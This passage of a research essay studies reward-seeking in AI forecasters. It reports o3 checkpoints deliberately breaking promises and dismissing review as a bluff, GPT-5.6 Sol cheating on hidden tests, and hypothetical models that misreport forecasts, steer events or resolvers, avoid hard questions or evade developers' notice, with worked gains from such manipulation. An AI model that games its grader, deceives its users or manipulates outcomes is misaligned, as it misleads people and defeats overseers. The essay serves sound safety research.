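The late checkpoint already broke promises before reading the documents, and learning from them that the grader rewards finishing the task barely changed how often it did so. The opposite belief had a larger effect. When the model thought the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise in 91% of runs, even though it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished. A developer who saw only those runs would have thought the model fairly honest.

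A second evaluation, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. The model's beliefs about the grader had little effect at the early checkpoint but a large one at the late checkpoint. The late checkpoint sometimes made the choice explicit in its reasoning. In one transcript the researchers chose as an example, it recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that a grader would run the unit tests, and decided to make the promise and break it.

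### Checking the measurement on models with known goals

Nobody knows in advance whose preferences o3 follows, so the researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to follow a known party. They used three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party each time. In the comparison between the grader and users, for example, the copy trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points for comprehensions.

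The results were less clear on three other sets of tasks, where the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the copy, not the method, because the original model already favoured the grader and this copy had learned its new role least well. They also show that training had shifted the copy towards users on every set of tasks. Even so, someone who didn't know the copy's history would have concluded from these results that it served the grader.

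A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks where they could earn reward by altering the tests. On short Python problems, the average gap in the grader's favour for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had separately judged that gpt-oss-120b developed the stronger tendency to cheat. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so training them to cheat on tests seems to have made them attend more to what graders reward in general.

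All these results depend on the assumption that the documents changed only the intended beliefs. The researchers didn't broadly compare the models' other behaviour before and after this training. They also adjusted the procedure many times before it worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model might mean only that the model hadn't come to believe the documents.

### Reward hints and cheating on tests

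*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler experiment on o3 checkpoints. The model is instructed to give an odd or an even number, but a field in the prompt contains a hint that the other kind earns reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than both the early checkpoint and the released o3.

Over training, the model followed the hint more and more when the field had a name such as "score" or "grade", but it didn't follow the hint when the name was "cost" or "loss", so the hint's conspicuousness alone doesn't explain why the model used it. By the end of the run, it would decode a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is hard to read. It still sometimes followed the hint when told that doing so would be misaligned or that a person would review its reasoning. In some cases it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

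The lower rate in the released o3 suggests that later safety training helped. In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers said the biggest question was how far this training had removed the tendency rather than only masking it.

A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows related behaviour in ordinary testing. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that it had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

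The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if the model completes it in 50% of attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it left out the affected attempts. METR considered none of these figures robust. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

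A high cheating rate doesn't show whether a model has learned a collection of tricks or is working out what the scorer will accept. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR judged that the OpenAI agents that attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July seemed mainly motivated by understanding how their evaluation's scorer worked.

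*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) found mixed evidence on whether more capable models game their tests more. One comparison found more gaming in more capable models except among GPT models, another found the same except among Claude models, and a third found less gaming overall as capability increased. The results for o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence that gaming always increases with capability.

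### Guessing what the test is for

In psychology, "demand characteristics" are cues that let people in an experiment guess its purpose. Participants may then act as they think the researchers expect, without caring how the study turns out. Language models could be doing something similar. They have read about reinforcement learning, graders and alignment tests, so when a task resembles one of these, they may start to reason about what it tests. If that reasoning leads to higher-scoring answers, training reinforces it. On this reading, the model has learned to start by working out what a task tests, but it has no goal of being scored well. This fits Turner's view that reward can strengthen a way of thinking without becoming a goal.

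The o3 results fit this explanation and score-seeking equally well. Training on documents about graders gives a model information about what graders look for, and a model that habitually guesses the purpose of a task would use that information. The definition of reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues adopt includes both kinds of model, because it requires only that behaviour depend on beliefs about the grader.

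A model that guesses what a question is testing would usually conclude that a forecasting question calls for an honest probability. After giving one, it would have no further interest in how the event turns out, unlike a model with the goal of being found correct.

Removing every sign of a test wouldn't show which explanation is right, because a model with a goal of scoring well would also have no score to pursue if it believed nothing was computing one. An experiment would have to vary whether the task looks like a test separately from whether the model believes something is computing a score. If the model is guessing, the grader gap should be largest on tasks that look like tests. If it has a goal of scoring well, the gap should appear wherever it believes there is a score, even in a request that looks like routine office work.

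Researchers could also make a test's apparent purpose conflict with its scoring. For example, a test could obviously be about honesty while a faulty script plainly awards points for something else. A model that follows the apparent purpose would be honest, while one that seeks a high score would take the points. The toy environment comes close to this. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint after reading that doing so would be misaligned, which is some evidence for a learned goal of scoring well. But the model often reasoned in circles about what the researchers wanted it to think, so it may have taken the warning as part of the puzzle. One of the researchers wrote in the discussion that the correct interpretation was "we can't tell what it is".

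Looking for the grading criteria isn't decisive evidence of reward-seeking either. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 checkpoints searched for the grader or opened its script in up to a third of runs on evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking. But this would help a model that is guessing as much as one that wants a high score. A more informative test would be whether a model gives something up for a better score, for instance by picking easy questions when the user needs answers to hard ones.

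### From unit tests to a scoring formula

These results come mostly from programming, where an agent that can edit files and run commands has many ways to pass a test without solving the problem. A model graded by Brier score on a fixed outcome has far fewer ways to score well without forecasting well.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference could be. If one programming task in ten has a faulty test, and exploiting it raises the reward from 0 to 1, a model that thinks about its grader gains an average of 0.1 per task. If one forecasting question in fifty has a predictable resolver error that lets a score-seeker cut its expected loss from 0.20 to 0.16, as in the earlier example, the score-seeker gains an average of 0.0008 per question. That is 125 times smaller, though leaked answers would raise the forecasting gain.

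How reassuring this is depends on what made the grader gap grow in o3. If the cause was faulty graders, a clean forecasting reward should produce little or no growth. Højmark and colleagues suspect a broader cause, since keeping track of the grader helps a model earn reward in almost any environment. Their study has no comparison run in which the graders left nothing to exploit, so it can't show which explanation is right. Redwood's models show that rewarding cheating widens the gap, but not that the gap stays the same without such a reward. The perfect-labels experiment, in which honest solutions taught a model to cheat more, is a reason not to assume that it would.

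Even if training on forecasting doesn't make a model more likely to follow its grader, the model may keep that tendency from earlier training. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b, Mantic's starting model, had a gap of 33 points in the grader's favour on short Python problems. Højmark and colleagues point out that even a perfect grader would not be enough, since a model could still go wrong when nobody is grading it. But the 33 points come from choices about code style, and the researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. A model might follow its grader when it writes code but ignore it when it forecasts an election.

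### A proposal for testing forecasters

Researchers could measure this directly by adapting the grader gap to forecasts. What follows is a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

The first version would test a harmless style choice, whether to round probabilities to multiples of 5%. One copy of a forecaster would train on documents saying that its grader prefers rounded probabilities and users prefer exact percentages. A second copy would train on documents saying the reverse. Both would then forecast the same questions, and the grader gap would be the difference in how often they round.

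A second version would test whether beliefs about the grader can distort the forecast itself. In one set of documents, the grader favours bold probabilities and users want calibrated ones; in the other, these preferences are reversed. The table shows what three forecasters might report for an event they all consider 60% likely.

| Forecaster | Believes grader wants bold forecasts, users want calibrated ones | Believes grader wants calibrated forecasts, users want bold ones | Grader gap |
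|---|---|---|---|
| Plain forecaster | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Follows users | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Follows its grader | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |

Reporting 0.80 adds 0.04 to the expected Brier loss on such an event, so the last forecaster would give up accuracy to satisfy a grader that exists only in the documents. A positive gap would show that the model adjusts its forecasts to suit its grader, but not that it would try to influence the event.

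Researchers should measure the gap before, during and after forecasting training. They should also train a control copy on the same questions with randomly assigned rewards, much as Turtel and colleagues did with random preferences. If the gap grew only in the copy with real rewards, that would be the first direct evidence that rewarding accuracy teaches a forecaster to follow its grader. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, which had no earlier reinforcement learning, and with gpt-oss-120b would help separate what forecasting training teaches from what a model had already learned.

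The same experiment could help distinguish score-seeking from demand characteristics. Some documents would say that one class of questions is never scored, and the researchers would present questions from every class both as formal test items and as casual user requests. A score-seeker should show a gap only on questions it expects to be scored, however they are presented. A model that guesses what it is being tested on should show a larger gap on the formal items, whether or not they are scored.

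A gap of zero would be hard to interpret without two further checks. The researchers would need to ask each copy what its grader prefers, to confirm that it had absorbed the documents. They would also need to run the procedure on a forecaster deliberately trained to please its grader, to confirm that the procedure can detect such a forecaster. Testing both versions with the grader, users and developers as the three parties would take 12 finetuned copies per checkpoint, a third of the number for o3. With 300 forecasts from each copy and rounding rates near 50%, sampling error alone would be about 8 points either way, so finding a gap much smaller than the 33 points in gpt-oss-120b would take several times as many forecasts.

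## A score-seeking forecaster facing open questions

Even a clear result from that experiment would not show what a grader-following forecaster does with a question about next year. The o3 results make such a model plausible. If one exists and people are using it on open questions, its behaviour depends largely on when it expects to be scored.

*Recursive forecasting*, a 2026 proposal from Redwood Research, begins with a fictional forecaster called Requiem. By August 2032, its users have relied on it for several months. Its one- and two-week forecasts are extremely well calibrated, and its one-month forecasts are noticeably better than those of the best humans. Its short-range forecasts tend to be dry and hedged, but when the users ask about the presidential election on 7 November, it gives polished, compelling reasoning. Over the following weeks, events keep contradicting that reasoning,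 even on intermediate questions that Requiem would normally get right. By October, the users have seen the same pattern on several distant questions.

Requiem's developers had always rewarded it shortly after it answered, so they could use the real outcome only for questions that resolved within about a month. For longer-term questions, they used a reward model, a second AI system that judged the answer immediately. Requiem learned to forecast accurately on the short-term questions, but on the longer-term ones it learned to give answers that the reward model would score highly.

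The election result can't affect the score of a model like this, because the model is scored three months before anyone votes. Demski's readers worried that a forecaster would have a motive to steer events. This model's short horizon removes that motive, but its users get a bad forecast. Redwood Research adds that Requiem need not be seeking a high score at all, since a habit of flattering the reader would produce the same answers.

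Training on resolved questions would have avoided this history. A developer who asks in 2032 about an election held in 2031 can score a three-month forecast against the actual result within seconds. But the problem could return once people use the model. If the model detects that a question is open, it can infer that nobody can compute a Brier loss today. A model that seeks a score today must then predict what else somebody might be scoring.

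### A chain of short forecasts

Redwood's remedy is to replace the distant forecast with several short ones, so that Requiem gets a score for each answer within about a month. On 7 August the developers ask Requiem to predict the answer it will give on 7 September, when they will ask it to predict its 7 October forecast. On 7 September they ask that question and score the August answer by how close it came to the September one. On 7 October they ask who will win, and score the September answer by how close it came to the October forecast. On 7 November they score the October forecast against the result.

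With a squared-error score, the best answer at each step is the average of the forecasts the model expects it might give at the next step. Suppose that in August Requiem thinks the September evidence is equally likely to support a forecast of 0.5 or 0.7. Answering 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.01, while answering 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.10. Only the October forecast is scored against the real result, so its best value is an honest probability. September's best answer is the average of the honest probabilities expected in October, which is also an honest probability, and the same reasoning applies to August.

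Redwood Research argues that if the August model could foresee a mistake in the September model's forecast, the September model would have a reason to avoid it, so the best strategy at every step is to aim for the truth. The developers would explain this to the model, because the proposal is mainly a way to get good forecasts from a model that can already make them.

Other motives can distort the chain. Suppose the model likes optimistic forecasts enough to add 0.02 to whatever it would otherwise report, and knows it will do the same in later forecasts. For an event with a 60% chance, it reports 0.62 in October, 0.64 in September and 0.66 in August. Redwood expects training on the chain to correct this, because each exaggeration adds to a measurable error at the next step.

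The model must also believe that the developers will follow through. If it thinks the arrangement is a test, it may go back to writing answers that look good. The developers must also still control the score at the end. A score-seeker might answer a question about whether AI systems will seize power with whatever it expects those systems to reward afterwards.

Redwood also warns about forecasts that affect their own resolution. In its example, several AI companies ask a forecasting system whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules for the next six months. The system predicts that most will speed up. Each company concludes that holding back alone would achieve nothing, so it speeds up, and the forecast comes true largely because the companies read it.

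Recursive forecasting ties Requiem's score to later events, which removes its indifference to the truth but also gives it an incentive to make those events predictable. The chain spreads this incentive across its forecasts. When every forecast is honest, the expected losses along the chain add up to the expected loss of a single forecast, which is 0.24 for an event with a 60% chance. The August forecast accounts for only 0.01 of this, so the August model can gain at most 0.01 by making September more predictable. The later forecasts account for the remaining 0.23. Unless the race is effectively decided by early October, much of that falls on the last forecast, made when the election is only a month away and within Requiem's horizon.

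### Which score, and how long an episode

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* offers a way to think about which score a model would seek. It builds on the behavioural selection model, which treats a trained model's motives as competing for influence over its behaviour. A motive gains influence when it produces actions that cause training to reinforce it.

A forecaster's research and reasoning produce a report, the report earns a score, the score changes the model, and people later use the changed model. A motive can be directed at any of these steps. Habits such as looking up base rates and allowing for the time remaining are directed at the research and reasoning. A score-seeker aims for the score. Another model might aim to be the one people end up using, and a schemer forecasts well to get something beyond that, such as long-term power. Redwood uses the term "fitness-seekers" for models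 that aim for the score, being selected, or something close to these.

Since all these motives can lead to about equally good scores on resolved questions, it matters which one training produces most easily. Redwood thinks fitness-seeking has an advantage over scheming because it needs less reasoning. A schemer has to keep working out that a good forecast serves its long-term aim, and training might remove that step because good scores don't require it.

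Some fitness-seekers aim for a high reward over the whole episode, while others aim only for a high return on their current action, meaning the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. Most of the forecasting projects give a single reward at the end of the episode, so the two kinds behave alike there.

When a developer rewards intermediate steps, a model's early actions can serve a different goal from its final forecast. For example, if the model gets a bonus for each useful document it finds, as well as a Brier reward at the end, discounting can lead it to choose early searches more for the nearby bonus than for the final forecast. Redwood thinks this narrow focus on nearby reward may make a model safer, because the model has less reason to coordinate its separate actions against its developers.

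An episode also doesn't have to match a conversation. Suppose a developer asks the model in October to find errors in its August forecast and rewards that review separately. The review is then a different episode, and a model whose only goal is its current reward has no reason to defend the forecast. But if a tournament gives one total score for the season, all the season's forecasts share a reward. A model that treats the season as its episode then has months to improve its total.

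A score-seeking forecaster may act as though it is always in training, which Redwood calls "conditioning" on being in training. Such a model does what would score best in training, however strong the evidence that it is in use, much like the loss-minimizing agent that Hubinger and colleagues described. If it has trained only on resolved questions, it will report honestly even on questions about next year.

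Training could favour conditioning, because a model that slackens whenever it thinks it is in use will sometimes do so during training and lose reward. Redwood Research cautions that this pressure may be weak if the model becomes more confident in use that it is outside training than it ever was during training. A question about last month's news could give it that confidence.

### Four expectations about the score

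The table compares what a score-seeker might do with an open question whose event has a 60% chance, depending on the score it expects.

| Expected score | What serves its goal | Interest in the event |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unclear; it may rely on other motives or act as if in training | None from the score |
| When it answers | An answer that impresses whoever is scoring | None |
| When the question resolves | An honest forecast, or influence if it has any | 0.20 after reporting 0.6 |
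| A lasting record | Whatever improves the record, including its choice of questions | 0.20 on this question, plus an interest in later ones |

A forecaster's behavior is hardest to predict when it expects no score at all. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that a model that wanted high reward throughout training, and then finds strong evidence that there is no reward, might act as though it were still in training, or other drives might take over. Those drives could be helpful, or they could be worse than score-seeking if the model starts to reflect on what it wants and settles on a more ambitious goal.

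*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up from the team behind the o3 study, similarly warns that a learned wish to please graders might not carry over to situations without a clear grader. But a forecasting question looks almost the same in use as in training. Højmark and colleagues expect a model to reason about graders most on tasks that resemble its training environments and to rely more on pleasing the user in ordinary chat. A formal question with a deadline and resolution criteria would probably bring out any score-seeking the model had learned, though the same question in casual conversation might not.

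If the model expects a score when it answers, it behaves like Requiem. Its answer depends on who it thinks is judging. A human reader may reward confidence, while a second model may reward length or a balanced tone. If a developer instead scored forecasts on open questions by their closeness to the market price, the event's outcome would not affect the model's score, but the score would improve if the price moved towards its forecast. The model might be able to move the price if traders read what it writes.

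The danger in these cases is that users will trust forecasts that don't deserve it. Redwood Research calls output "Potemkin work" if it looks good wherever anyone can check it and may be poor everywhere else. Long-range forecasts fit this description because users act on them long before they can check them. A developer could look for the problem as Requiem's users did, by comparing the model's long-range forecasts with its answers to intermediate questions that resolve sooner.

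Forecasting an event gives a model a stake in the outcome only if the model expects to be scored when the question resolves or cares about a lasting record. If its goal is to be found correct on one question, that stake ends when the question resolves. A model that cares about its record also has reason to protect its reputation, because people who trust it will ask it more questions and act on more of its answers.

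The motive that Redwood calls deployment influence-seeking produces a similar interest for a different reason. A model with this motive aims to stay in use, and a good record serves that aim only because developers keep forecasters that score well. It would give a less accurate forecast if a more accurate one would make the developers suspicious. It would also avoid interference that someone might trace to it, which makes it more cautious and harder to catch than a model that aims only for a high score.

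### What influence is worth

Under the Brier score, a forecaster that has reported probability r scores r² − (1 − r)² = 2r − 1 better if the event happens than if it doesn't. This stake is 0.20 at r = 0.6, 0.80 at 0.9 and zero at 0.5. Below 0.5 it is negative, so the model gains if the event doesn't happen. The further a forecast is from 0.5, the stronger the model's motive to bring about the outcome it rated more likely.

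Suppose the model submits its honest forecast of 0.6 and then finds a way to raise the event's probability to 0.9. Its expected loss falls from 0.24 to 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.18. This reduction of 0.06 is the stake (0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20) multiplied by the 0.3 increase in probability.

The model does better if it plans the influence before it reports. If its wording or actions can raise the chance to 90%, it reports 0.9 and its expected loss is 0.09, as in the earlier example of a model that only believed it had this influence. That is 0.15 lower than the 0.24 it would expect from an honest forecast without interference. It could not have made this gain in training, where the questions were already resolved.

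Smaller shifts are worth less, and the gain shrinks faster than the shift.

| Chance after the model's influence | Expected loss if it reports that chance | Gain over 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 0.2379 | 0.0021 |
| 65% | 0.2275 | 0.0125 |
| 75% | 0.1875 | 0.0525 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The gain of 0.0021 from a one-point shift is about as large as the 0.002 margin by which the model Afifi and colleagues trained beat Claude Opus 4.5. A forecaster with a slight influence on many questions could therefore rise in a close ranking without forecasting any better.

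### Readers, tools, resolvers and the choice of questions

A forecast can affect an event most directly through the people who read it. Their power over the event matters more than how many of them there are. Millions of people may read an election forecast without changing the result, but one person who asks whether they will still be in their job next year can make either answer come true. The model also usually writes an explanation, and two explanations can support the same probability while one makes resigning sound more sensible. If the model expects its explanation to persuade the reader, it can adjust the probability to match.

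A forecaster with tools can influence outcomes even if nobody believes its forecasts. In its discussion of recursive forecasting, Redwood Research warns that self-fulfilling forecasts may become much harder to deal with if the model acts in the world between forecasts. It notes that using the model only for forecasts would limit the problem but make the model much less useful.

This problem could arise in ordinary work. Suppose an office assistant tells its user that it has a 90% chance of finishing a report by Friday. It then has a stake of 0.80 in finishing, which is what the user wants. If it says 10%, it has an equally large stake in missing the deadline. A model that wants to be found correct would then have a reason to work slowly, and this would work even if no one believed the forecast.

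A score-seeker can also benefit from influencing how an event is recorded, rather than the event itself. Suppose one outcome in ten is ambiguous, and the resolver would normally record half of those as yes. A model that could get them all recorded as yes would raise the chance of a recorded yes from 60% to 65% and improve its expected score by 0.0125. This might be possible on an open question if the resolver searches the web and reads the model's published analysis.

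A score-seeker may find it easier to predict the measurement than to answer the underlying question. Redwood Research imagines asking a model which method for detecting misaligned AI will prove most effective, when the only available measure is how well each method works on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. A score-seeker would recommend the method it expects to do well on those models, even if that method would miss real misalignment, so it could predict the measurement correctly while giving its users bad advice.

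If the model can affect which questions it answers, it can improve its record without influencing any event. Suppose half its questions concern events with a 60% chance and half concern events with a 90% chance. Honest forecasts have an average expected loss of 0.165. If the model avoids the harder half, by declining them or steering users towards easier versions, the average falls to 0.09. Its record looks better, but it has become less useful. OpenForecaster tended to answer "Unknown" under its first reward, which shows that a model can learn to avoid hard questions when training barely penalizes doing so, although it doesn't show that the model was thinking about its score.

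The closest experimental evidence comes from recommender systems. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a system scored on how well it predicts what its users will click. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its users' interests and driving away people who are hard to predict. In their simulation, adding a selection step to ordinary training produced larger changes in the user base for the same level of performance. Because they built the simulation so that recommendations would affect users, it shows how a training method can exploit such an effect but not how large the effect is in practice.

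### Whether short episodes can teach a long horizon

One objection is that training on resolved questions lasts only minutes, so a model that learned entirely from immediate scores would seem to have no reason to pursue a score that arrives in November.

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later, makes this objection precise. It defines the "incentivized episode" as the period over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimize. By definition, training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about anything after that period. For a forecaster working on a resolved question, the period runs from its first search until its forecast is scored.

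The same study argues that a model trained over a short period may still learn a goal that extends beyond it. Its example is a model rewarded for collecting gold coins in environments where coins are the only gold objects. A model whose goal is to collect any gold object earns as much reward as one whose goal is to collect coins, so training harder for high reward doesn't distinguish them. Resolved questions likewise can't distinguish the two kinds of score-seeker.

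Forecasting may make the longer goal easier to learn than other training does. The prompt gives a simulated date and asks about an event weeks or months after it. If the model believes the date, its answers will always have seemed to be scored much later, even though the scores arrived within minutes. The models that Chandak and colleagues started from usually took 2024 to be in the future. A model like that would not need to extend a short-term goal to distant outcomes, because its questions had always seemed to be about distant outcomes. A model that recognized the date as simulated would have learned something closer to wanting an immediate score.

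Developers may also lengthen the horizon without meaning to. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple prediction problem. In each round, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best predictions are zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number removes the randomness from the first number in the next round. Such a prediction adds about 0.25 to the current loss but reduces the next round's loss by the whole variance of the first number.

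With ordinary gradient descent, the learners behaved as the researchers wanted and did not try to reduce later loss. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, and varies their settings. The learners could then fail badly, giving up accuracy in one round to make the next more predictable. The loss formula had not changed, but the outer selection step rewarded learners for benefits that gradient descent did not account for.

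A forecasting company could reproduce this outer step slowly by releasing several models, comparing their live records after a season, and building the next generation from the winner. A model that had influenced a few outcomes might win. With so few models and one comparison a season, the selection pressure would be much weaker than in the experiment, and luck would decide many comparisons. Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in their simple tests but not in the recommender simulation.

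The horizon might also grow after training. Redwood Research speculates that if a model already has a weak long-term goal alongside a short-term wish for reward, the long-term goal may prevail when the model reflects on its motives, because wanting reward now gives it little reason to preserve that wish.

The objection is stronger against a goal of building a lasting record than against a goal of being correct on one question. A model that accepted a worse score now to improve a later one would lose reward in training. Without live selection between models, building a lasting record therefore seems the least likely of the score goals to emerge.

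### Little leverage and no practice

Another objection is that a forecaster has little power if it can only produce text. Redwood Research partly agrees, saying that it seems hard to shape the world deliberately by repeatedly answering the same forecasting question, though less so if the predictions are very influential. The objection is convincing for most tournament questions, such as those about foreign elections or next month's inflation figure.

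Where readers control the outcome, the model can gain from exaggerating even if it is unsure that its forecast will influence them. Suppose reporting 0.9 raises the chance of the event from 60% to 90% with probability q and otherwise changes nothing. The expected loss is 0.09q + 0.33(1 − q), which is lower than the honest forecast's 0.24 whenever q is above 37.5%. A smaller exaggeration requires less confidence. If reporting 0.65 might raise the chance to 65%, doing so lowers the expected loss whenever the model thinks the probability of that effect is above one in six.

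Redwood Research sees task size as another limit on power. A model that cares only about its current episode has less opportunity for ambitious interference if its task is small. Running a few searches and giving a number for one question is a small task, while running a company's planning for a year is a much larger one, even if forecasts are only a minor part of the work.

The remaining objection is that a forecaster trained on resolved questions has never influenced an outcome, so it has had no feedback on how to do so. It may also have lost the inclination to try. Redwood Research notes that a reward-oriented model need not reason about its reward at every step, because it can store most of that reasoning as habit. A model trained on resolved questions would form the habit of reporting what it believes. If it never reconsiders that habit, it will answer open questions honestly too, and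 in practice it will be a plain forecaster.

Redwood Research, however, expects fitness-seekers to adapt quickly to new incentives, because they mainly need to update their beliefs about what earns reward and then reason about how to get it. The late o3 checkpoint gives this some support, since it kept its promises far more often after reading that graders reward honesty. But keeping a promise takes no new skill. Rewording an answer to persuade one reader is also familiar to a language model, which has learned from a great deal of persuasive writing. Arranging for a bill to pass, however, would require planning that forecasting episodes don't train.

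A score-seeker's first attempts at influence would therefore probably be small and verbal. Redwood expects developers to notice most reward-seekers before they become dangerous, because a model that cares only about its current reward has little reason to wait for a better opportunity. But a forecaster's early attempts would be harder to notice, because a slightly slanted explanation followed by a correct forecast looks like good work.

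Developers could look for the motive directly with what Redwood Research calls an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer a model control over its own reward inside an isolated system. For a forecaster, they could offer the ability to edit the recorded outcomes before scoring. A plain forecaster would have no reason to change them, while a model that was trying to get a high score would set them to match its forecasts. A model that left them alone might have no such goal, but it might also not believe the offer, or be hiding its goal so that people would keep using it.

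## Scoring designs that remove the stake even from a score-seeker

Developers might find through testing that their forecaster is a score-seeker. Several proposals aim to make such a model safe to use anyway, either by changing what it can gain from an event or by limiting how it can affect one. Their success depends on whether the model has learned to seek the score its grader computes or to be found right by anyone who later checks.

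### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

The earliest of these designs comes from *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017). The paper makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about a question-answering oracle: it is arbitrarily intelligent, it wants reward, and at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, which would give it the highest reward available. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove the temptation, but then it would have no reason to answer well.

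Their solution, the counterfactual oracle, uses a lottery. In a small random share of cases, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. In all other cases the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

R = I_E S(F, o)

where o is the answer, F is the quantity in question, S is a proper score, and I_E is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if it is not. A hidden answer can't affect F, so the oracle does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer.

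Suppose the system hides 1% of answers. An event has a 60% chance of happening if nobody reads a forecast or if the published forecast is 0.6, but publishing a forecast of 0.9 would raise the chance to 90%.

| Report | Brier loss if hidden | Brier loss if read | Average loss that the grader counts | Average loss over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.0024 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.0033 | 0.0924 |

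A model that wants the actual score reports 0.6, because the grader counts only the cases in which exaggeration would fail. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with a diagram of two worlds, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the second world, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the real one. But a model that wants to be found right by anyone cares about all the cases and does much better by reporting 0.9.

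Even a weak motive to be found right could outweigh the official score. Exaggerating adds only 0.0009 to the loss that the grader counts but removes 0.1485 from the loss in cases that people read. A model with both motives would therefore exaggerate if it gave an unofficial success more than about 0.6% of the weight it gave an official one. Hiding half the answers would raise that threshold to 60%, but users would lose half their forecasts.

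The design also assumes that the model can't affect the lottery. With a negative Brier loss as the reward, a hidden answer earns less than zero on average and a read answer earns exactly zero, so a score-seeker would prefer its answers to be read. Adding 1 to the reward would reverse that preference. Answers must therefore be hidden by a random process that their content can't influence.

### What an unread forecast tells its readers

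A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if its users did not read the forecast. To show how this differs from predicting the outcome when people see the forecast, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the prediction stayed hidden, each company made a fixed profit between 0 and 25. When investors and consumers saw the prediction, the profit was 70% of that fixed amount plus 60% of the prediction.

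The network learned only from cases where its prediction was hidden, and its error fell to zero on those cases but not on published predictions. For a company that would make 6 if nobody saw the forecast, the trained network predicts 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. Only a published prediction of 10.5 would come true. The experiment shows which answer the network learns under this design, but it doesn't test whether the design would restrain a score-seeker, since nothing suggests that this simple network had a goal of scoring well.

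People who want a warning often need a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks an oracle about future risks wants predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. The 2014 Ebola forecast, for example, described what would happen if nobody intervened. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* also proposes a variant that hides answers only in the imagined world the machine uses for planning, so real answers would not have to be hidden. But developers would have to be able to specify that world, and a language model trained by reinforcement learning has no separate planning component for them to edit.

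The original design also has practical limits. The scoring system must be safe from manipulation, an assumption Turner disputed when Dai proposed automated scoring. Someone must also be able to measure the outcome in the hidden cases. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work and the answer is hidden, the hospital still has to try the treatment so that there is an outcome to score.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second answer. Such repeat questions would be hard to avoid today, because users who don't get a forecast from one model can ask another.

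Training on resolved questions already resembles the hidden cases, since nobody can change last year's election by acting on a forecast of it. The lottery adds a reason for honesty on open questions, because the grader might score any answer. But if a question resolves in three months, the lottery gives no such reason to a model like Requiem, which ignores rewards more than a month away.

### Making forecasters compete

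Hudson's approach instead lets people read every forecast. The decision-maker asks several forecasters what would happen under each available action, then chooses an action. Because the questions cover each action separately, forecasters don't have to predict how the decision-maker will respond, but a forecaster could still lie about one action to steer the choice towards another.

In Hudson's main example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One group of patients has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. A single forecaster maximizing its score reports exactly 70%, because a higher number would trigger the care and make the forecast badly wrong. The patients therefore get no extra care.

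Asking for separate forecasts of the risk with and without extra care doesn't solve the problem. If the forecaster is honest, the hospital provides the care and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.16. If it falsely reports a 95% risk with care, the hospital withholds the care, and the forecaster's honest forecast of a 90% risk without care has an expected loss of 0.09.

Hudson's solution is to score each forecaster relative to its rivals. Forecaster i receives

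S_i = s(p_i, q) − (average of s(p_j, q) over the other forecasters j)

where s is an ordinary proper score, p_i is the forecaster's prediction for the action taken, and q is the true probability of each outcome under that action. The decision-maker compares the most favourable forecast that anyone gave for each action and takes the best.

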